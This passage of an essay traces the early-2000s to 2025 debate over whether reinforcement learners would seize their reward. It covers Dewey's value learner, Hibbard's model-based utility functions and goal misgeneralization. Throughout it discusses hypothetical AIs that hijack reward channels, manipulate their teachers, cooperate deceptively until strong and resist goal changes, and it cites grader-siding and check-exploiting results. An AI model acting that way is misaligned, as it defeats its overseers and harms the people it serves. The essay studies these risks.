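Goertzel had his own reasons for not treating AIXI as a guide to engineering. The previous November he had told the list that intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and that Hutter's work showed how a program could do this with unlimited computing power. Hutter later posted extracts from that discussion on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. They describe the work as more exciting in theory than in practice, because AIXItl has to try every program up to a given length before choosing the best one. Another participant thought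 the computing problem was less severe than it looked and might be manageable for a machine of human intelligence.

### From AIXI to a machine taught by feedback

Yudkowsky's test is about the programmer, but for his wider warning about machines, it matters whether a system taught by feedback would fail as AIXI does.

AIXI behaves well under supervision because it predicts what would happen if it didn't, whereas a simple policy-gradient learner makes no such prediction. While the learner is still weak, it will sometimes stumble on something like an attempt to seize its reward. Its teachers will usually catch the attempt, so the return will be low and such attempts will become rarer. The learner has no way to delay them until they would succeed.

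A policy-gradient learner can still fail without warning. One game-playing program seemed perfectly trained to reach a coin, but it had learned to run to the right. The coin was always at the right-hand end of its training levels, so the mistake showed only when somebody moved the coin. The program was not deceiving anyone. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of safety for both planners and policy-gradient learners. But the disaster Yudkowsky described, in which the AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop, requires a machine that plans ahead, or at least one that training has selected for behaving well only when watched. The evolution strategies that passed their supervisor's check and then exploited the flaw had been selected in this way.

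The two kinds of failure also call for different precautions. Varied training levels would probably have exposed the running program's failure, but they might not expose AIXI's, because AIXI would behave well in every level where misbehaving wouldn't increase its reward.

Novamente doesn't fit either description well. In a 2002 essay on AI morality, Ben Goertzel proposed to give it values through both explicit programming and teaching by experience. He arranged the values in a hierarchy and a network, and argued that a system with this structure was more likely to keep its values as it repeatedly modified itself to become more intelligent. The builders of a machine that plans by explicit values would have some of the worries that go with planning. They would mostly worry about whether the values were right and would last, as with the car-painting AI, rather than whether the machine would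 take over a reward channel.

Yudkowsky apparently never published the full critique of AIXI he had planned, and readers of the website LessWrong later had to refer one another to the 2003 messages. One commenter there, discussing Ben Goertzel's differences with the Singularity Institute, pointed out that nobody knew whether a machine that approximated AIXI would even be intelligent. The commenter thought each side should start from the kind of AI the other had in mind. Goertzel made a similar complaint in his essay on the institute's "Scary Idea", writing that anyone who wanted a clear argument for the institute's claim had to construct one.

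### Dewey's premise

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* started from AIXI and supplied part of such an argument in 2011. A draft was circulating by April, while the organizers of that year's AGI conference were still deciding whether to accept it. Dewey argued in an appendix to the draft, "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", that such agents would take control of whatever rewards them.

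Welch complained that Dewey had written a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning. The draft seems to have described its agents only as reward maximizers. In the published abstract, Dewey does mention reinforcement learning, and claims that in practice it can produce only agents "whose goal is to maximize expected rewards". Since people have other goals, he concludes, AGIs based on it will often work at cross-purposes with us. Whatever prompted the change, it turned a result about agents like AIXI into a claim about a whole field of engineering.

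The premise is true within Dewey's mathematics, where a reward maximizer is defined by a formula that selects the action with the highest expected total reward. But engineers build reinforcement learners by choosing a learning algorithm and running it, not by writing down that formula, and the resulting system's goal, if it has one, depends on what the algorithm produces. Williams had published one such algorithm, the policy-gradient method, nineteen years before Dewey's paper. A simple policy-gradient learner like the one in the toy world will probably miss the best available reward. It also doesn't represent reward at all, so its goal can't be to maximize expected reward in the sense that AIXI's is.

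One could defend Dewey by noting that he was writing about *ultraintelligent* agents. A learner that keeps missing the best available reward is not very good at reinforcement learning, and perhaps an ultraintelligent one would never miss it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar claim with the necessary condition, that its warning about seizing reward applies *insofar as* an algorithm is able to maximize expected reward. That leaves open whether training makes a system more intelligent by bringing it closer to maximizing reward. It might in some cases, but the Sokoban network got better at planning while it planned for boxes on targets, and nothing in the experiments suggested that it would have to start planning for reward to improve further.

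The question has stayed open. In a discussion below *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a commenter asks whether reinforcement learning teaches a system what reward looks like and how to plan for it, or only gives it attractions and aversions. The commenter thinks many human values are attractions and aversions of this kind. The reply is that the answer probably depends on the setup.

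Dewey's conclusion could still hold without his premise. A learner that doesn't want reward may still want something people don't, such as getting to the right-hand end of a level. But Dewey would then need a different reason to expect a clash and a different account of what the machine would do. He predicts that it will go after the source of its reward, and a machine that wants to run to the right would have no special interest in that.

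### Learning a utility function

Dewey offered two alternatives. The first, the observation-utility maximizer or O-maximizer, is a fixed-utility planner. The second is the *value learner*, which doesn't know its utility function at the start. It considers many possible utility functions and weights each one by how probable the evidence makes it:

action = argmax Σₕ P₁(h | past, action) · Σ_U P₂(U | h) · U(h)

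Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, past and future. P₁ gives the probability that h will follow from an action, and P₂ gives the probability that U is the right utility function if h occurs.

Suppose the hospital robot thinks its task is equally likely to be delivering parcels or getting the right medicine to patients. One plan delivers 10 parcels, of which 4 reach the right patient. A slower plan delivers 6, all to the right patient. The fast plan scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and the slow one scores 6, so the robot chooses the fast plan. Then a nurse complains about a mix-up, and the robot raises the probability of the medicine task to 80 per cent. The fast plan now scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 and the slow one still scores 6, so the robot switches to the slow plan. It responds to the complaint without having the goal of avoiding complaints.

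The result then depends on P₂, which the designers have to write. Suppose the robot could pester the nurse until she says that only parcels matter, and still deliver 9 parcels, 3 of them to the right patient. If P₂ counts her statement as strong evidence, the robot becomes almost certain that only parcels matter, and the plan scores nearly 9. If P₂ gives no weight to statements made under pressure, the probabilities stay at 20 and 80 per cent and the plan scores 4.2. A value learner with a badly written P₂ would therefore manipulate its teachers for much the same reason that AIXI would. One LessWrong commenter noticed the general problem that the paper introduced two probability functions without specifying them, so any flaw in the approach could lie in the parts that somebody would fill in later.

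Dewey reported afterwards that most people he talked to at the conference had understood his basic argument, that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly and that researchers needed other frameworks. Almost nobody seemed convinced that the problem was urgent or that anyone could solve it.

### Hibbard's rewriting

The draft drew a sharp objection from Hibbard, who argued on the AGI mailing list that every O-maximizer is a reward maximizer in disguise. In the draft, the O-maximizer assigns a utility U(o) to each possible outcome o and estimates the probability P(o | h) of that outcome given a history. Hibbard defined a reward of zero for every step before the last, and for the last step m

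rₘ = Σₒ U(o) · P(o | h)

Maximizing the total of these rewards is the same as maximizing expected utility, so the two agents always choose the same action. Hibbard asked why O-maximizers wouldn't behave badly too if reward maximizers do.

Dewey replied that rewards in his framework come from the environment as part of what the agent observes, so one can't define a reward as the result of a formula and then call the agent a reward maximizer.

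The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the bad behaviour carries over. Suppose a planner in the toy world has a utility function that counts steps of Work. Hibbard's version gets nothing until the tenth step, then a reward equal to the number of steps it worked. If the agent computes that number from its own history, it can get at most 10, and it works throughout. Suppose instead that a counter on the laboratory wall computes the number and sends it to the agent as an input, and that two Reaches in a row let the agent make the counter send 1,000. A reward maximizer will reach, but the planner with the utility function won't, because 1,000 on the wall doesn't change how many steps it worked.

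The argument about reward hijacking depends on an input that the agent can predict and control. Hibbard's construction has no such input, though it still uses the word "reward". Dewey had the stronger argument on this point, but his reply applies only to the quantity that the agent plans for. An O-maximizer can still fool its own sensors. One participant in the LessWrong discussion described it putting a video screen in front of its cameras, and another suggested calling this "The Pornography Problem" to distinguish it from wireheading.

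### Welch and the hardware

Welch raised a similar objection from engineering in the Usenet thread that Tyler had started on 25 April. Once built, an O-maximizer must contain hardware that calculates expected value. One can see it as two machines, one that produces a number and another that picks actions to make that number as high as possible. The hardware is part of the physical world, so the agent can modify it. Welch concluded that any sufficiently intelligent agent will discover this option, whether the designers count the calculator as part of the agent or part of the environment.

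Dewey answered on LessWrong that being able to rewrite its utility calculator doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. A reward maximizer tries to maximize the rewards it will receive, whereas an O-maximizer evaluates future outcomes with its current utility function and isn't trying to make its calculator show a high number. If it considers rewriting the calculator, it judges the resulting world by its current utility function, and that world usually doesn't score very well.

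Goertzel had drawn this distinction in 2009, between a future one will consider good and a future one considers good now. It answers Welch as long as the machine works as the formula describes, but Welch gives a reason to doubt that it will. A real machine might contain a shortcut, like Eurisko's self-crediting rule, that lets plans that raise the number win even when they lead to a world that is bad by the present standard. Welch thought designers could find ways around wireheading, for instance by tying a machine's reward so closely to the rest of its workings that the machine would break before it could tamper with the reward. He expected an arms race between such measures and growing intelligence, which might limit how intelligent a machine could become.

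He also liked the value learner, and suggested building one by putting sensors in people's brains and broadcasting their reward signals to robots, which would try to maximize some combination of those signals. He thought that writing even one person's ethics into a reward function would mean copying that person's entire brain. He recognized a flaw in the sensor proposal, which was that a robot could block or fake the signals.

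### Learners that do not look ahead

But Welch also thought that no practical AI would simulate the future before every move, as Dewey's agents do. He argued that nobody could predict where a ball thrown into a cluttered room would be twenty seconds later. A practical machine would instead learn which action had worked best in similar situations, and take it. His example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, whose neural network estimates the chance of winning from any position. After each game, learning nudges its estimates for the positions that occurred towards 1 if it won and towards 0 if it lost. Welch wrote that when an observer thinks the program is protecting a piece, the program doesn't know that it is doing so and only picks the move that "felt" best.

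TD-Gammon is a slightly awkward example because it looks ahead a little. It tries out each legal move, gets the network's estimate for the resulting position, and picks the move with the highest estimate. Later versions searched further. It can look ahead because the rules of backgammon give it a perfect world model, so it doesn't have to learn one. But Welch was right that most of its skill lies in stored estimates and that many learners work without any search.

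This picture fits badly with his certainty about wireheading. He had argued that an intelligent agent will eventually understand that it could modify its own reward. A machine that only repeats what has worked cannot act on that understanding until it has already tried modifying its reward. TD-Gammon will never modify its scoring routine, because nothing in its experience connects a backgammon move with that routine.

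Welch had an answer to this, though he didn't offer it as one. He thought that people learn to plan. When a chess player thinks through a position, the brain runs a sequence of trained habits that act on memory instead of on the arms and legs. On this view, a learner with no search in its basic mechanism could learn to plan, as the Sokoban network later did, and could then work out that its reward can be tampered with. But a learner can use planning to pursue whatever goal it has acquired. To conclude that it would wirehead, Welch would have to show that it pursues reward. He assumed this, describing all our behaviours and beliefs as ways of maximizing an internal reward.

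Tyler disagreed about look-ahead. He wrote that you don't normally know what reward you will get until you know what circumstances you will be in, and that this is why the brain contains an elaborate world simulator. He thought planning was more practical than Welch made it sound, because a machine could predict high-level descriptions instead of raw sensor readings and run whole sequences of actions as habits, so it would need to plan only when it had a decision to make. Welch replied that the brain works out the value of actions beforehand, by passing rewards back to earlier actions. Tyler was describing a planning reward maximizer and Welch something like a Q-learner, and each claimed that the brain was the kind of system he described.

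### Can either kind be made to do anything?

Dewey's draft showed that any agent can be written as an O-maximizer by using a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent does what it would do anyway, and 0 to the rest. Dewey therefore did not claim that O-maximizers behave in a characteristic way. Tyler concluded that if any agent can avoid wireheading, some O-maximizer can.

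Welch thought the same trick worked for reward maximizers, in which case Dewey's distinction would make no difference. Tyler at first disagreed. He imagined a machine that has received a reward of 1 each time it took action D and 3 each time it took action E. With a utility function that favors D, the machine can still take D next. A reward maximizer would choose E based on this record. Welch replied that the designers also control the rewards, and if they wanted D they wouldn't have given such a high reward for E.

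Tyler came to accept this idea, which he called *universal action*. He thought designers could train a reward maximizer to produce any finite sequence of actions in response to any finite sequence of inputs, if they could program its reward function and give it false memories from before it existed. The memories would list every possible sequence of inputs and the action that brought the most reward after each. With only three possible inputs and sequences of up to ten steps, the list would already have 88,572 entries.

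So both kinds of planner can imitate any agent over a limited period. This undermines Dewey's distinction less than Tyler thought. A designer who fills in 88,572 entries has already decided what the machine should do in each case, and the worry was always about cases that nobody foresaw. In those cases, the two planners follow different rules. The reward maximizer extrapolates from its memories to whatever now seems likely to bring reward, while the fixed-utility planner applies its utility function. Tyler had a better point when he asked how anyone could tell a machine to maximize, for example, temperature rather than the reading on a thermometer. He didn't think that appealing to expected utility solved this.

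### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

In November 2011 Hibbard proposed an answer in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He accepted that agents could delude themselves if their utility depended directly on what they observed, as Dewey, Ring and Orseau had argued. His agent calculates utility in two steps. It first infers a model q of its environment from its history. It then scores a history h by what the model implies about the hidden state of the world:

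U(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u(z)

where z is a possible course of events inside the model and u scores those events. Mennen's later suggestion for AIXI rests on the same idea.

Suppose the agent wants boxes and can either do honest work, which produces 10 real boxes, or take over the camera feed, which would then show 40 boxes in total by the end of the episode. If its model gives probability p to those 40 boxes being real, it values the takeover at 40p and chooses it only if p is above 1/4. A reasonably accurate model therefore protects the agent from fooling itself. An agent with a bad model that put p at 30 per cent would expect 12 boxes and take over the feed.

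The designers have to write the utility function u before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution was to write specifications of the things that matter, which the agent would match to structures in its model once it had learned one. He acknowledged that this builds in assumptions about the environment and wouldn't work in every possible world, but he expected it to work for machines that people design to act in the physical world. Yudkowsky's smiley-face objection applies to the matching step. If a specification of a happy person also matched a mannequin, it would lead the agent to make real mannequins, without any self-delusion.

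Hibbard also argued that, under some common assumptions, such agents would choose not to modify their utility functions even if they could. Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning against him in 2002, when he predicted that a machine trained by reinforcement would freeze its own goals. Hibbard now presented this resistance to change as an advantage, which it is only if the utility function is right.

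Even an agent that does not delude itself can corrupt its reward generator when its utility depends on people. Hibbard (2014), a book on the ethics of AI, discusses both dangers. For example, an agent that counts satisfied people might switch on everyone's pleasure centres. Its model of those people would be accurate, but it would have changed the source of its values.

Hibbard insisted that O-maximizers were reward maximizers, but seven months later he had based a safety proposal on the difference between them. The proposed agent is a planner with a fixed utility function that depends on a learned model, and it has no reward input that anyone could take control of.

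### Muehlhauser and Hibbard in 2012

Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, exchanged letters with Hibbard from April to July 2012 and published them. They began with six statements about AGI that they both accepted. Hibbard had asked that one of them say AGI posed "existential and other serious risks" instead of calling it a potential existential risk. The other risk he had in mind was a machine that correctly understood what its rich and powerful owners wanted and dominated everyone else on their behalf. Muehlhauser shared the worry but thought the technical problem was at least as serious.

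Hibbard thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values. He argued that people learn one another's values by living together, and that AIXI's world model would include a model of human values, since these are part of the world. Any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would therefore be intelligent enough to learn what people care about. Muehlhauser agreed, but replied that a machine able to learn human values need not be motivated to act on them. AIXI, for example, would use its knowledge of human values to predict which actions lead people to reward it, and that knowledge would be just as useful for deceiving them.

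On 20 April Hibbard made a narrower argument. He said that no written summary of human values would be accurate, much as linguists' hand-written rules had worked worse for language processing than statistical learning from real examples. But he argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so a reasonable utility function based on people's values should do the same, and an AI with such a function wouldn't kill everyone for their atoms. In May he added that this would hold for a "broad range" of ways to combine people's values. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, that some philosophers would prefer a painless end to humanity, and that a machine would still need to know what counts as a human. Hibbard withdrew the word "broad" but kept the rest of his claim.

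All of this concerns planners that score futures with a utility function. Muehlhauser had contrasted them with reinforcement learners on 16 April. He wrote that the hardest part would be building an AI able to carry out a goal like "learn human values and maximize that", as opposed to "some kluge or reinforcement learner" that couldn't take such a goal at all. On 20 April, Hibbard replied by asking why Muehlhauser disparaged reinforcement learning when he had described AIXI, which is a reinforcement learner, as a milestone.

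Hibbard then explained that he had informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent that tries to maximize the discounted sum of future utility, though he tried to keep to the standard meaning in his mathematical papers. In the standard meaning, he said, the values are rewards that the environment sends to the agent, which he didn't consider a reasonable model of real agents. Dewey, Ring and Orseau had shown problems with that arrangement, and other utility functions could avoid them. Hibbard had already used the term loosely in 2006, when he called reinforcement learning simply a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. A fixed-utility planner fits that description as well as AIXI does.

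Muehlhauser replied the same day that he was using the term in its traditional, narrower sense. He wrote that reinforcement learning was an important advance, but that nobody could build a Friendly AI from a reinforcement learner or any other existing design, and that AI would therefore be disastrous by default. He cited Dewey as his authority.

In a footnote from around the same time, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm suggest that the reinforcement learners of their day might never become superintelligent, because such an agent doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. If that is right, the disaster would have to come from some other design.

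In the narrower sense that Muehlhauser and Hibbard had now agreed on, a reinforcement learner is an agent that receives its reward from the environment, whether or not it predicts that reward and plans to get it. AIXI fits this definition, and so does a policy-gradient learner during training. Dewey's argument applies only to AIXI, because AIXI chooses its actions by planning for reward.

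## How much of the disagreement was about words

In April 2012 Muehlhauser and Hibbard clarified what each meant by "reinforcement learning", but they still disagreed about how hard it would be to make AI safe. So the dispute can't have been entirely about words, though part of it was, because for years people had drawn conclusions about one kind of machine and received replies about another.

### Banning the word

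The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. In an example he borrows from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel.

Chalmers's method is to ban the contested word and see whether the parties still disagree. Without "go round", the people in the squirrel dispute can say that the man passes north, east, south and west of the squirrel and never gets behind its back. They agree on both points, so the dispute is over. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether a woman is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether she pushed the victim.

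The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, which means roughly that settling it would at least partly settle the old one. If it contains another suspicious word, the parties ban that word too and repeat the process. Many disputes turn out to be partly verbal but also contain a real disagreement. The result also depends on who is arguing. Chalmers thinks a dispute about free will may be verbal between two philosophers and real between two others.

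The method can fail when a language has no other words for what is in dispute. If English had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to say what they disagreed about, even though the disagreement was real. Chalmers believes this happens only with a few very basic concepts.

Words can also matter when a law contains them. Hibbard's 2003 draft law would have regulated the "initial reinforcement value" of powerful learning machines, so a court might have had to decide whether a fixed-utility planner has one.

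### Four claims without their key words

The table applies the method to four claims from the dispute.

| Claim | What its supporters had in mind | What its opponents had in mind | What dissolves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning can make a safe AI | Hibbard: any machine that learns from results, including planners | Yudkowsky: a planner whose goals come from examples and feedback | Whether intelligence is possible without it | Whether examples and feedback can convey the right goal |
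| A reinforcement learner will seize its reward source | Dewey and Muehlhauser: a planning reward maximizer | Hibbard in 2003: a machine that has come to care about people | Counterexamples that don't plan for reward | Whether powerful learners will plan for reward |
| A machine clever enough to be dangerous will not mistake a smiley face for a happy person | Hibbard: a learner rewarded for agreeing with people | Yudkowsky: a planner that scores futures with a learned recognizer | Whether it can tell the two apart | Which of the two it will try to produce |
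| Reward maximizers are just utility maximizers | Hibbard and Welch: any agent that maximizes a number | Dewey: two planners that get the number in different ways | Nearly everything | Whether a real machine would follow its formula |

Yudkowsky seemed to contradict himself about AI safety. He held that a reinforcement architecture would be fatal, but also that reinforcement learning was not enough for intelligence. Hibbard pointed to this in June 2006, arguing that an unintelligent machine is no threat, so anyone who thinks reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence should consider its safety moot.

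Without the term, Yudkowsky might have said that a machine that only strengthens whatever brought reward will never become very intelligent, and that a very intelligent planner will be deadly if it gets its goals from people's examples and feedback. Both opinions can be true because they are about different machines.

Hibbard's remark that a ban would eliminate intelligence also becomes less controversial, since it now means that no machine can become intelligent without learning from the results of its actions. Yudkowsky could accept that, because his own AI in the thunderstorm learns from results. In his 2006 reply, Hibbard pointed out that Yudkowsky, too, separated an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, which was all Hibbard meant by using reinforcement learning as a framework. By that standard, the Friendly AI that the institute wanted to build would also be a reinforcement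 learner.

The word "supervised" caused a smaller confusion. Yudkowsky used it in the textbook sense, for learning from labelled examples, and so thought the story about the tanks was relevant. Hibbard explained that in 2001 he had meant reinforcement from trainers outside the machine. This shows that he had not proposed the army's method, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a trainer's smile, like a label on a photograph, gives the machine information about one case, and the machine still has to generalize to others.

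That leaves a real disagreement about whether people can convey what they want precisely enough through examples and feedback. If the two men had agreed about this, they would probably have agreed about most of the original claim.

The claim that a machine will seize its reward can mean two things. The first is that a machine that plans to make an incoming number as large as possible will take control of the number's source if it predicts that doing so will make the number larger. Nobody in the dispute seems to have rejected this conditional statement, and Hutter's doubts about AIXI concerned whether taking control would increase the number. The second is that a machine will take control of a number's source if that number changes the machine's settings. This is false of the simple policy-gradient learner in the toy world, which will probably never press the button.

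*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* makes the claim without the ambiguity. It reserves "dangerous AI" for a very advanced agent that plans over the long term using a learned model of the real world and meets certain other assumptions. It treats the chance that people will build other kinds of advanced AI as a separate question. The claim therefore doesn't apply to learners that don't plan, so they can't serve as counterexamples to it.

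The confusing words in the claim about smiley faces are "mistake" and "recognize", and in June 2006 Hibbard and Yudkowsky came close to using Chalmers's method on them. Hibbard had described a machine that recognizes people and their emotions "as accurately as any human". Yudkowsky objected that this made the right answer sound like a feature of the data, and suggested "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard agreed that this wording was better, but they still disagreed afterwards, so the choice of verb wasn't the whole problem.

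But "classify" is ambiguous too. It can mean predicting which label people would give to a smiley face, or sorting possible futures into those the machine will bring about and those it will avoid. Both men expected a superintelligence to be able to tell a smiley face from a person, and it could presumably also learn which one people call happy. They disagreed about whether the machine, when choosing its actions, would sort futures the way people would sort them.

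Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* (2008) that where we draw the line around "smile" depends on our purpose in drawing it. Someone sorting works of art might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, but someone telling a superintelligence to produce smiles would not want a painting to count. A machine that is given only labelled pictures has no information about that purpose.

This is also where the method may fail. Suppose two people agree on every fact about a woman whose pleasure centres a machine has permanently switched on, including what she feels and says. One thinks the machine should produce more people like her, and the other disagrees. Their dispute is not about words, but they have no way to state it if they can't say "happy", "good" or "should".

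Of the four claims, the claim that reward maximizers are just utility maximizers is the most about words. Hibbard was right that one can write the number a planner maximizes as a reward or as a utility, and Dewey was right that it matters whether the number arrives through an input the agent can tamper with. That leaves Welch's prediction that the hardware of a real machine would eventually lead it to tamper with its own calculation, whatever formula its designers had in mind. This prediction is about engineering, so redefining terms can't settle it.

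### Hibbard's machine was a planner too

Yudkowsky's and Dewey's warnings about planners did apply to what Hibbard proposed. He defined reinforcement learning broadly enough to include planners with world models, and the machines he described were often planners of this kind. He wanted the machine he described in 2001 to predict future human happiness, and his 2006 precautions against a motive to kill make sense only for a planner.

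Yudkowsky told Hibbard on 6 June 2006 that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but that introducing it would have taken too much space. He chose a passage from Hibbard's column because the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people and he wanted a quotation from a journal. His chapter therefore gave readers a story about a neural network and tanks instead of an exactly defined planner, which may have made the disagreement seem to be more about algorithms than it was.

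Hibbard eventually conceded the main point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He writes that an AI built on the idea he had published in 2001, 2004 and 2008 would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". He calls this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, citing Hutter's 2005 book and Dewey's paper. Powell had put a similar case to him six years earlier, of a machine that leaves people's pleasure centres switched on.

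Under Hibbard's broad definition, a warning about any one algorithm did not refute his position, but the category he was defending included the dangerous planners.

Hibbard still considered the argument about smiley faces mistaken, and added that his admission had made it moot. It is moot if the only question is whether the 2001 design was safe, but the two failures need different remedies. A rule against altering people would not help if the machine also classified mannequins as happy people. Even a machine that identified happy people perfectly might still have a reason to alter those who were hard to please.

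The objection also applies beyond Hibbard's case, because some current proposals for reinforcement learning involve planning with a learned model. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes a plan for making such agents steerable. Its author, who has worked for years on the safety of agents that combine actor-critic learning with a world model, expects the plan to produce an AI like a human sociopath, which cooperates only while that serves its interests. People in the field still argue about whether learning with a world model counts as reinforcement learning, and some, like Hibbard, describe reinforcement learning as a problem to solve rather than a technique.

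### From seizing reward to wanting the wrong thing

Dewey's argument doesn't apply to a learner that was shaped by reward but never came to represent it. The defenders could still reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, and Yudkowsky had published the main idea of that argument four years before Dewey's paper.

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is about evolution and does not discuss AI. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, so people who liked them tended to have more surviving children. Now that both are cheap, the same taste leads people to overeat, which can harm their health and even their chances of having children. Someone who deliberately tried to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it did not give people the goal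 of having as many as possible.

The essay uses a screwdriver to illustrate the same point. Its designer meant it to turn cross-head screws, but it won't change shape when its owner needs to turn a flat-head one, because the purpose was only in the designer's mind.

If training resembles evolution in this respect, a system shaped by reward may not want reward, just as people may not want descendants. Yudkowsky's principle therefore counts against Dewey's premise that reinforcement learning can produce only agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. In 2012, Muehlhauser cited Dewey to show that a reinforcement learner would be disastrous by default, but Yudkowsky's 2007 essay might have been a better source for that claim.

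Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made this idea central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage from the book on how an AI can depart from what a company intends. The company may train the AI to do something other than what the company had in mind, the training may produce unexpected motives, and the AI may satisfy those motives in new ways once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

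*Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website, lists a question that the chapter addresses: if wanting the wrong thing is a disadvantage, why doesn't training remove it? One answer is that it may not be a disadvantage during training. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but the small gap between what they liked and what was good for them grew large when they invented fast food.

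To see how this differs from seizing reward, suppose three hospital robots have trained on the same ward, with a reward of 1 for each parcel a nurse signs for. All three plan, but they have learned different goals. Later, each finds an open rubbish chute and an unlocked tablet that records signatures.

| What the robot wants | During training | After finding the chute and the tablet |
|---|---|---|
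| Patients to get the right medicine | Delivers parcels | Delivers parcels |
| Reward | Delivers parcels | Signs for everything itself |
| An empty trolley | Delivers parcels | Tips the parcels down the chute |

The robot that wants an empty trolley ends up with no reward and doesn't mind. Locking the tablet would stop the robot that wants reward, but would do nothing about the chute. The designers would have to find out what each robot wants, or change the training so that the three robots behave differently from one another while training can still correct them.

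The new argument runs as follows:

1. Training strengthens goals that lead to high reward in the situations where it takes place.
2. Several goals do equally well there.
3. The system may acquire one that its designers did not intend.
4. With more knowledge or power, it can pursue that goal in ways that harm people.
5. If it plans, it has a reason to prevent people from changing the goal.

This argument doesn't require the system to know about reward, so it covers learners that Dewey's leaves out. But its last step still requires planning. The program that learned to run to the right had the wrong target, but it would never have hidden this or resisted its programmers, as a planner with the wrong target might. Yudkowsky wrote in *Magical Categories* that a machine that wanted smiles would appear to work well while it was weak, because pleasing its programmers would be the only way to get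 them. A commenter on the essay argued that those early smiles would be trivial compared with what the machine could make later, so its main reason to behave well would be to deceive the programmers.

The Friendly AI thesis can therefore survive without the claim that the machine will seize its reward, though it then depends more on facts about training. One can deduce from AIXI's formula and a few assumptions about its situation that it would take control of its reward channel, but there is no formula for predicting which goals a trained network will acquire or how often they will be dangerous.

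This was a smaller change for Yudkowsky than for Dewey, because the smiley-face argument of 2006 was already about a machine that acquires the wrong target and pursues it. The argument did not require the machine to pursue its own reward.

### What trained systems have learned since

Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply to the book's chapter title with "You do get what you train for." They reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They compare training to how people learn. Someone raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

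Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence favours them. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail and antisemitism, as distinctly human and not as signs of alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour, even that of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office.

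The point about the genome seems right, and it weakens the analogy. But controlling every parameter doesn't guarantee that a program learns the intended goal. The designers of the program that ran to the right had this control, and it still learned the wrong target. In the example of lending at interest, a child hears the rule discussed and applied in many different situations, so the example mostly supports the claim that varied training works better. The disagreement is also not only about how to interpret friendly behaviour. In the o3 experiments, further training made the model side with its grader more often. That result is evidence of a motive that a company would not have chosen, though it doesn't show that the model wants to kill anyone.

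*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. A breeder chooses which animals to breed from, much as a company chooses its data and rewards, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour. On this view, complaining that people don't maximize their descendants is like complaining that a language model doesn't maximize its reward signal in every possible situation. It would be more useful to ask how reliably breeders get the traits they select for. The comparison is imperfect because breeders have to wait for useful mutations to appear. Some who argue this way suspect that even careful breeding for friendliness would eventually fail, though only at a level far above human ability.

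Deep learning has also led people to reconsider Hibbard's proposal. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of training a network on sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones, which networks now do. Readers have also pointed out that language models answer no when asked whether tiny smiley faces would be a good substitute for happy people.

The essay's argument from numbers, a larger version of the 2006 argument about eighteen new things, also looks weaker. There are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort all possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 dots into smiles and everything else, and an astronomical number of these would fit any set of examples that people could realistically label. A machine therefore needs a bias towards some rules over others, but that doesn't make a bad bias likely, and networks have learned to recognize faces and many other things very well.

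How much this helps Hibbard depends on what the 2008 essay claimed, which people have argued about at length. Some read it as predicting that a machine would fail to learn what happiness is. Others say that Yudkowsky always expected a superintelligence to understand people perfectly well and not care. The essay supports both readings. Yudkowsky writes that the real problem is communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which sounds like a problem of learning. But he then supposes that Hibbard did convey exactly what he meant by a smile, and predicts that the machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Better learning helps with the first problem, but not with the second, where the machine has learned the concept perfectly and the concept is the wrong goal.

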